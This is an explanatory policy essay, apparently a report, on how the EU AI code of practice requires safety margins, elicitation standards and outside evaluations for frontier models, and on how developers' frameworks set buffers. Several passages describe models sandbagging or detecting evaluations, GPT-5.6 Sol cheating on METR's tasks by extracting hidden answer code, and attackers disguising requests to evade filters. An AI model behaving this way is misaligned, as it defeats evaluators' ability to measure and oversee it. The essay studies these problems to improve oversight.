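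All this goes into the developer's Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory explains how it manages systemic risk. The framework must describe and justify the tiers and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This forecast bears directly on the margin, because a developer that expects to pass the next tier in three months has less reason to rely on a narrow gap than one that expects to take two years.

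### What the margin has to cover

Under Measure 4.1, the developer applies its criteria to each systemic risk, "incorporating a safety margin", and decides whether that risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take into account the limitations, changes and uncertainties of three things.

The first is the sources of the risk, for which the code gives the example of a capability improvement after the assessment. The sources also include circumstances outside the model, such as how many people might misuse it and how motivated they are. A developer that assumes few people would attempt a biological attack has to consider how sure it is of that assumption.

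The second is the assessment itself, where the code lists under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer could use its own record of past assessments to choose a margin. Suppose that later testing raised the scores of its last four models by 4, 7, 9 and 16 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would have covered only one of those models, while a margin of 15 would have covered three. Four models are a small sample, and the next one may differ, but a developer with this record would find it hard to defend a margin of 5.

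Sampling noise and sandbagging also belong under this heading. Measure 4.1 does not mention sandbagging, but the code's glossary defines deception to include a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". If a model may have done this, the developer's assessment has a serious limitation.

The third is the effectiveness of safeguards, which people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert. The simple margin in the first section, S + m < T, concerns only a test score. Under the code, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable after taking safeguards into account, so it must also allow for having overestimated the safeguards.

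The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a weapon, and without safeguards it would give useful help to 200 of them. A filter that stops 99% of those answers lets 2 through. If attackers learn to disguise their requests and the filter stops only 90%, 20 get through, even though the model's abilities have not changed. If the capability test was also wrong, and the model could really help 350 of the 1,000, then 35 get through, more than 17 times the original estimate of 2. A developer that had raised only the capability figure, from 200 to 350, and still assumed the filter stops 99% would have expected 3 or 4.

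The code's margin clause requires a developer to cover all three headings, but not every example. The examples follow "e.g.", whereas the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a signatory must cover. A developer could therefore leave out historical accuracy if it had no earlier assessments to examine.

"Take into account" is the weakest part of the requirement. A developer that considers each uncertainty and concludes that a very small margin is enough has arguably taken the uncertainties into account. The main protection against this is the requirement that the margin be appropriate.

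### What "appropriate" demands

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The developer may achieve that purpose through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. The state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

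A margin is suitable only if it could cover the errors that worry the developer. An extra 5 points might cover the noise in a large test, but not the error from a model that had hidden half its ability. "Necessary" is more ambiguous, and a developer could use it to argue against a margin wider than the evidence called for. But the code also says that signatories will interpret it in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That favours asking whether a narrower margin would still serve that objective, rather than whether the developer can argue for it.

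Best practice might be a weak requirement at first if developers have no agreed method for setting margins, because there would be no accepted standard to judge them against. However, one of the code's opening principles is that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the threshold is 40% of the tasks, a rough margin may be enough for a model that solves 2%, provided the developer knows that refusals didn't cause the low score. A model that solves 30% needs a more careful method.

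The margin must also be appropriate *for the systemic risk*, so a single figure is unlikely to suit every test. An error about biological weapons could lead to many more deaths than an equally large error about some kinds of cyberattack, which is a reason for a wider margin in biological weapons tests. A developer also has reason to set a wider margin where its tests are weaker, for example if it has measured cyber skills with hundreds of realistic exercises but manipulation with a few short conversations. The code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully, so a lack of data does not justify a small margin.

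The EU code's definition is clearer than SB 1047's undefined "reasonable margin for safety" because it gives signatories a purpose and a standard of practice to work from. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep a record of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a particular method. Even so, two careful developers could read the definition and choose different margins for the same test, such as 10 and 25 points.

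### A tier is not a ban

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. That determination must include the margin, so a signatory cannot calculate the margin and then ignore it when deciding whether to proceed.

Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. The framework must describe the safeguards that each tier requires, which would make little sense if every tier ended in a ban. An invented framework for biological risk shows how this works:

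| Tier | Tasks solved | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Monitoring for suspicious use |
| 2 | 40% | Filters on answers, and detailed biology help only for vetted customers |
| 3 | 70% | No release, because the developer trusts no available safeguard |

The developer uses a margin of 15 points, so it treats a model that solves 30% of the tasks as if it had solved 45%. That places the model in Tier 2, though its measured score is below Tier 2. The developer adds the filters and the vetting, assesses the risk again and may release the model if it now finds the risk acceptable.

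A model that solves 60% of the tasks is treated as if it solved 75%. That puts it in Tier 3, where the developer cannot release it, but only because the developer chose that rule for its own framework. The code does not name a score or an ability at which every signatory must stop. Another company could assign the same safeguards to Tiers 2 and 3 and justify releasing the model.

Under the code, a developer can describe a model as highly capable of causing harm and still release it if its safeguards reduce the risk enough and the developer has left an appropriate margin for their failure. Virkkunen appeared to take a stricter view in October, when she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

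If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The margin applies again, and the developer must now consider uncertainty about the new safeguards, which is greater for a filter nobody has tried to break than for one that has survived a year of attacks.

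The same duties apply if the risk will foreseeably become unacceptable "soon". Like the words "come close" in the early version of SB 1047, this overlaps with the safety margin, which already has to allow for improvements after the assessment. The margin and the "soon" test probably differ in timing. A developer might leave enough room for ordinary gains and then learn that a major upgrade will arrive next month. Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act then, even though the current model still passes.

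Measure 4.2 also covers more stages of a model's development and use than SB 1047 or SB 53. The final SB 1047 would have banned certain uses and releases but not training, and SB 53 bans none of the three. A signatory to the code must stop developing a model, or using it inside the company, if the risk from doing so is unacceptable. That could matter for accidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened in tests rather than in products.

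The evidence is more limited during development, though. The code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and again when certain changes occur. At other times, the developer can use lighter tests, such as automated ones, which need not meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. These tests are more likely to miss something, so a developer that relies on one to decide whether to continue training should leave a wider margin than it would at release. The code doesn't state this explicitly, but it follows from the duty to account for an assessment's limitations.

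### Explaining the margin

A signatory must defend its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the signatory made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

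The code does not define "details". At a minimum, a reader would need to know what the margin is measured on, how wide it is and why. A statement such as "We applied a conservative margin" gives none of this. "We treat a model as Tier 2 from 25% rather than 40%, because our earlier tests were up to 16 points too low" gives the AI Office something to check, such as why the margin is 15 points when the largest known error was 16.

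The conditions define when a developer's justification stops holding. For example, a developer might write that its justification holds as long as no published technique raises the model's score above 40%. If a technique later raises it to 50%, the developer has reason to update its report under Measure 7.6 of the code. Writing the conditions down also makes it harder for a developer to claim afterwards that it could not have known when its margin would run out.

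The AI Office also gets the evidence behind the decision. The Model Report must include all results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. It can use the samples to check whether a low score came from failed attempts or from refusals, which a percentage alone would not show.

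A signatory normally has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still provide an interim report without delay. The interim report can leave out some of the test documentation, but it must contain everything in Measure 7.2, including the explanation of the safety margin.

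The AI Office should receive the framework slightly earlier. A signatory has to approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office access within five business days of approval, which leaves about a week to study the tiers before release. The code gives the AI Office no power to approve or reject either document, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

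Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and Model Report, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information. A summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level but need not include the size of the margin. The code relies less on publication than SB 53 does and instead relies on a regulator that can read the full text.

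### Who decides whether the margin is wide enough

One objection is that the developer chooses the tier, the margin and the justification, and requiring a margin achieves little if the developer can raise the threshold to offset it. A model passes if its score plus the margin is below the threshold, so only the difference between the threshold and the margin affects the result. A threshold of 40% with a margin of 15 points clears any model that scores below 25%, while a threshold of 80% with a margin of 30 points clears any model that scores below 50%. The second developer can truthfully report a margin twice as wide while using a far more permissive test.

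Several European organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including test results.

The AI Office can contest all three parts of a developer's choice. A tier must be appropriate, and the developer must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. If biologists found that a model solving 40% of the tasks already gave serious help to an attacker, a developer would have trouble defending a threshold of 80%.

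The AI Office could challenge a margin with its own tests. Suppose a developer reports a score of 30% and adds 15 points, for a total of 45%, but the AI Office's experts get the same model to 50% with tools that were available at the time. The margin would then have been too small by the developer's own measure. The developer might have an excuse if the experts used an obscure method, but if they used a common one, the higher score would be evidence of negligence.

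The justification is the easiest of the three to check because it requires no testing. The AI Office can read the Model Report and see whether the developer considered the risk's sources, the assessment and the safeguards. It also receives unredacted reports from competing companies. If most of them leave a 15-point margin on a similar test and one leaves 3 points, the AI Office can ask that company to explain the difference. Customers and journalists couldn't make that comparison, and the companies could only do so if they shared their figures.

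These powers make the code much harder to satisfy with vague promises than SB 53, but the AI Office has limited resources to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Good elicitation can take specialists weeks for one model and one risk, and the unit has to cover several large developers that release new models every few months. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, and Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

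The AI Office also depends on the companies for much of what it knows. Virkkunen admitted that the office had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. An escaped agent leaves traces in other people's computers, but a safety margin that is too narrow may leave no evidence until someone misuses the model, so the AI Office would have to actively look for the problem.

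To fine a developer, the Commission must also find that it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, which is harder to show because there is no accepted formula for the right margin. It would be easy to challenge a company that left out the margin or ignored the possibility that its safeguards might fail, but much harder to challenge one that carefully defended an 8-point margin over ten pages, particularly if the AI Office had no test results of its own.

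The reply is therefore right about the law, and the objection is a fair description of practice up to December 2026, by which time no reported case had challenged a tier or a margin. Developers have the most discretion where the science is weakest, as with sandbagging, and the least where the AI Office can repeat a test. A harmonised standard could reduce that discretion by prescribing a method for calculating margins. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published, so the current wording of the margin requirement may be temporary.

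## The EU code's rules on elicitation and later changes

The size of the safety margin needed depends on how much a test can miss, so the EU code also regulates the tests. Appendix 3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues sets standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Lighter tests during development are exempt from these standards, but signatories must use the results to decide whether to test more deeply or carry out a full assessment.

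Appendix 3.1 requires the full evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if it is accurate in its own setting, which takes enough tasks, repeated runs and a model that hasn't seen the answers in training. It has external validity if its result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. It is reproducible if someone else can run it and get a consistent result.

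### What Appendix 3.2 demands

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use elicitation techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art" and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The glossary defines elicitation as work that helps measure capabilities that "can likely be attained", so a low score from the model as sold is not enough if ordinary fine-tuning would raise it.

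The appendix also requires the signatory, at a minimum, to match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in its own risk scenarios and to match the context in which it expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. That context covers products planned or under consideration. It also covers known uses of similar models, unless the signatory can rule out similar uses of its own model.

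The code has no separate rules for closed models and models with downloadable weights, but the same words demand different tests:

| | Closed model on the developer's servers | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match misuse actors | Prompts that get around refusals, repeated attempts, long runs, the attacker's own software; fine-tuning if customers can buy it | All of these, plus fine-tuning on specialist data and removal of refusals, with no rate limits or monitoring |
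| Match expected use | The developer's own products, planned features and customers' known integrations | The tools and agent software that people already use with similar models |

A closed provider can sometimes rule out a use by blocking it, but a developer can rule out very little once anyone can download the weights. In the ARC-AGI-3 example from the first section, a developer that sells retained reasoning and compaction would have to test with both turned on, whether its model is open or closed.

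The duty to match misuse actors depends heavily on the scenarios the signatory writes. If the signatory's biological scenario features only a lone amateur, it has to match only an amateur. However, the scenarios must be appropriate, and the state-of-the-art standard applies whoever the attacker is. (Early versions of SB 1047 used outside experts as the benchmark instead.) In a scenario where a model escapes human control by itself, there may be no misuse actor to match, so the rules on expected use and deception matter more.

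Matching a well-funded attacker can be expensive. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the code describes a non-state attacker with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 3.2 doesn't use that profile, but a developer could. At a hypothetical price of €10 per million tokens, €1 million would buy 100 billion tokens.

Most tests use far less. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They let models use between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, is usually run with a budget of about 64,000 tokens. They allowed 5 million, about 78 times as many.

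Scores rose substantially with larger budgets on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity ones. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so testing at a fixed small budget may underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than those of the last. McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve, because they used simple techniques and did not tailor them to each benchmark.

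In some runs, they also told the model whether its answer was correct. Hackers often get that feedback, because they can see whether a break-in worked. Someone trying to grow a pathogen gets it slowly, if at all, so the same test conditions might be realistic for hacking but overstate how much the model would help grow a pathogen.

Signatories must describe their elicitation in the Model Report and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public reporting with Appendix 3.2 and found that five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) did not mention elicitation methods. These five may have used such methods without reporting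 them. Of the five, only xAI is on the Commission's list of signatories.

Appendix 3.3 applies a similar standard to safeguards. The more a signatory relies on a safeguard, such as a filter, to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to defeat it. The signatory must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective.

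### Time, access and outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. As evidence of this expertise, the code suggests a PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. Teams must also have adequate computing power and staff, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings.

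The appendix requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats 20 days as the minimum, but the appendix's wording is looser. A developer could justify a shorter period for a simple test, and a new method might need longer.

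Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, according to Charnock and colleagues. They may still have had as much time as the code recommends, because they could have designed their tests before access began. But a week leaves little time to fix a failed test or build new software around an unfamiliar model. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

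Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the evaluator knows the answer and can read the probabilities the model assigns to each token, a single calculation may show that the model can give it.

Charnock and colleagues classify access to these probabilities and to fine-tuning as the current state of the art. They classify ordinary querying as best practice, even when the model version has no refusals. They based this on public information and accept that others may read the code differently. Their classification is awkward for developers because outside evaluators must also meet Appendix 3.2, and those evaluators probably could not match the state of the art in eliciting a downloadable model's capabilities without fine-tuning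 it.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluations in addition to the signatory's own. Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for this in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* while the code was still in draft, comparing internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams. They wanted to exempt only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final code has a similar exemption and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. It also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model.

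A signatory that finds no qualified outside evaluator may still release its model, but it must count the missing evaluation as possible additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the running example, a model's score of 22% plus a 15-point margin comes to 37%, so the model passes under the 40% threshold. If the developer adds 5 points because nobody outside the company has checked the result, the total is 42% and the model no longer passes. The code doesn't say how much to add, and a developer could claim that its own team was good enough to keep the extra uncertainty tiny.

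The code requires evaluators to be financially independent and free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions, but a contract can still limit what they publish. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review its post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

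### The second safety margin

The exemption for similarly safe models has its own safety margin, in Appendix 2.2. This margin concerns the comparison between a new model and an older "safe reference model", unlike the general margin in Measure 4.1.

An older model can serve as the reference if it has completed the code's full assessment and the AI Office has the model's report, or if it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The second option is lenient, because the model may never have gone through the tests in Appendix 3. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

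The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

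The signatory must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges the scores, the differences and its knowledge of the reference model. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that equal scores are enough. If the reference model and the new model both score 30%, any margin above zero makes the new model fail the comparison. The most sensible reading is that equal scores are enough only when the comparison is very precise.

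Ordinary tests are not that precise. If two models each solve about 30% of 200 tasks, and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score about 7.5 points lower. Giving both models the same tasks or adding more tasks reduces this error.

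If newer models gain more from large token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues found, two models could score the same on a benchmark that uses few tokens and differ widely on a long hacking exercise, which is a worse problem than sampling noise. The code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to run the benchmarks under the code's normal testing rules. A developer comparing a new model with a much older one should still leave a wider margin than the sampling noise suggests.

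A successful claim removes several duties:

| Duty | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Not required for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6) | Not required if the claim covers every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Not required |
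| Published summary of the framework (Measure 10.2) | Not required if all the signatory's models qualify |

The signatory must still run its own evaluations, apply the general margin and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the claim. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped. But the claim exempts the signatory from the outside tests most likely to show that the comparison was wrong, so an error in this margin could go unnoticed for longer than one in the general margin.

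Repeated claims could also let capability rise in small steps, as could happen under the early versions of SB 1047. The code limits this because a new reference model must normally have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped its outside evaluation arguably hasn't done so, though the text doesn't settle this.

### When the model changes

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. Examples include a new kind of use, a serious incident, a material improvement in testing methods, and a material change in capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer).

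If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the change on the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them after learning of the reason for the update.

Suppose a developer has cleared a model that scored 20% on a capability test and now wants to sell it with a web browser and four times as much computing power for each answer. Neither change requires retraining. If together they raise the score to 33%, the developer has to repeat the full assessment before selling this version. The new score plus the developer's 15-point safety margin is 48%, which exceeds the 40% threshold. If a customer builds the browser tool instead, the developer may find out only through its monitoring, and the more capable combination may already be in use.

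This rule is much stronger than SB 53's, which leaves developers to define what counts as a substantial modification. Its main weakness is the word "materially". A developer must estimate a change's effect to know whether the rule applies, and a quick test that misses the effect could lead it to skip the full one. Several small changes could also add up to a large one even if none of them seems material.

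The six-monthly update partly addresses this problem. It applies to a signatory's most capable models on the market, even if no single change called for a new report. The signatory can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception again relies on the signatory to notice a change.

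### How far testers can meet the standard

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows that a skilled evaluator with good access can still fail to get a usable number. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

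OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
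|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. If a model steals the answer, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task without stealing. Counting the attempt as a success probably overstates its ability, at least in the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

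METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was reasonable, but the conclusion relied on evidence from outside the test, some of which came from the developer.

The result is limited evidence about the code. METR's tasks involve software rather than weapons, and METR noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have produced a narrower range. The result still shows a source of error that more computing power and better tools would not obviously fix.

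Deception is harder still, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model to tell which kind each transcript was. They chose up to five questions for each model, since questions that worked well on one could work badly on another.

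Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed families the newest model did best:

| Family | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
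| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, which is different from noticing them unprompted or acting on that recognition. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which is questionable in a study of possible deception.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes notice, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In some of Apollo's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so these figures are lower bounds.

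A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't necessarily distort its score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models which said they were being tested behaved much the same. But it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A signatory whose model seemed to recognise a test could hardly claim that the test had ruled out sandbagging.

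One possible remedy is to alter a model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were dealing with a real user. Hua and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, did this with a model they had trained to act differently in tests. Outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to try the method, and it may not work on a model that learned to hide its abilities by itself. Appendix 3.2 asks signatories to minimise deception, which is realistic because nobody can yet promise to eliminate it.

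### Why better elicitation shrinks the margin but cannot remove it

As before, S is the test score. Let A be the most that the relevant people could get out of the model while the developer's decision stands. Leaving aside sampling noise, the gap between them has three parts:

A − S = u + h + g

Here u is under-elicitation, h is sandbagging, and g is what later techniques and changes will add. A margin is wide enough if it at least equals the whole gap. Better elicitation raises S and reduces u. It may also reduce h, but it can't reduce g much.

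The code requires both state-of-the-art elicitation and a margin against under-elicitation. A developer might object, with some justification, that this guards against the same problem twice. A developer that has fine-tuned its model and given it millions of tokens per task needs a smaller margin than one that ran a short quiz, and requiring the same margin from both would discourage good testing.

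Better elicitation can help a developer clear a model. Suppose a quick test gives a score of 20%, and the developer's record suggests that its quick tests miss up to 22 points, so the total is 42%, above the 40% threshold. A thorough test of the same model gives 27%, and past tests of that kind have missed up to 9 points. The total is now 36%, so the model passes even though its score went up. Another model might score 34% in the thorough test and fail with a total of 43%.

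The developer can estimate u by increasing its effort and watching the score. If successive doublings of the token budget give scores of 20%, 26%, 29% and 30%, more tokens will probably add little. If they give 20%, 26%, 32% and 38%, the test stopped too early and the margin should be wide. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can come from the test's limits, such as a cap on the number of turns. A model that deliberately fails would also produce a flat curve, so a curve that suggests u is small can also result from a large h.

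The case for a margin close to zero is strongest for a closed model whose developer tests it more aggressively than any attacker could. The developer can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model on specialist data, which customers cannot do. The score may then exceed what an attacker could get today, which leaves some room for error. This is a good argument for a small margin, but it depends on nobody stealing the weights and on future tools adding less to the score than the fine-tuning did.

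The margin for later gains also has to cover a longer period when a developer releases a model's weights. A closed provider can retest its model and restrict or withdraw it, so its margin has to last only until the next assessment takes effect. If new techniques add 1 percentage point a month, a closed provider that retests every six months and needs a month to respond has to allow 7 points. A developer that releases weights can't take back the copies, so it has to allow 36 points if people use them for three years. With a threshold of 40%, the closed model would have to score below 33% and the downloadable one below 4%, before allowing for any other error.

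## How developers have written and used margins

The EU code requires a safety margin but leaves its size to developers, so the margin depends largely on their own policies. Some early policies gave numbers for the size of the margin or the frequency of testing. The current documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on judgement. In the best-known cases, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

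### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

A developer knows roughly how fast its effective compute is growing, so it can convert a buffer in effective compute into time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, uses ninefold annual growth as an illustration. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, which the policy equates with 81-fold annual growth, the buffer lasts about five months.

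Converting a test score into a distance in compute is much harder, because the developer has to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would score before anyone has trained it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, according to the update log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had used "empirical observations and rough predictions".

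Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But the two faults make each other worse, because a test that understates a model's ability makes the model look further from danger than it is.

The revised policy noted the problem with the buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval is sensible only while progress is slow enough. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, which a sixfold buffer covers. If it grows 81-fold a year, it rises ninefold in six months, so a model could go from just below the alarm to past the danger level between two tests.

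In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced an "alert threshold". If progress made the safety buffer too small, Google DeepMind could adjust the threshold or test more often.

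### What the current frameworks promise

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside a separate document for regulators. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents the Frontier Compliance Framework as its document for SB 53 and says the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The announcement mentions a tiered system for evaluating capabilities but no safety margin. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

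A company can put a careful promise in its voluntary policy without making that promise enforceable under SB 53, but a misleading claim about the promise could still be a violation.

| | How the document describes the margin | What sets its size | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Appropriate safety margins" | Judgement, informed by preset test scores | No deployment until safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
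| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Safety buffer" below a critical level | The expected progress before the next assessment | Expert review and a response plan |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A "strong argument" that risk is low, with no numerical buffer | Judgement, explained in public Risk Reports | Protections that vary by threshold |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. California doesn't require a margin, but by using one document for both purposes, OpenAI has made a promise about margins that California can enforce. Because the promise gives no number or unit, the state could penalise OpenAI for leaving no margin but would struggle to prove that a margin was too small.

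OpenAI describes three tiers of capability in each of three areas: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control. A model in the second CBRN tier, for example, gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a tier, then weighs those scores against other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

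The document lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU code requires them for that risk. OpenAI says it is still developing its approach and thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests. The document also doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires. The full framework that the AI Office receives may include both the manipulation tiers and the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to explaining how to choose a buffer. It sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a "critical capability level" before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level is a score of 40%, models gain 2 points a month, and the next assessment is six months away. The alert has to be at 28% or lower. If models start gaining 4 points a month, Google DeepMind can lower the alert to 16%, or keep it at 28% and test every three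 months.

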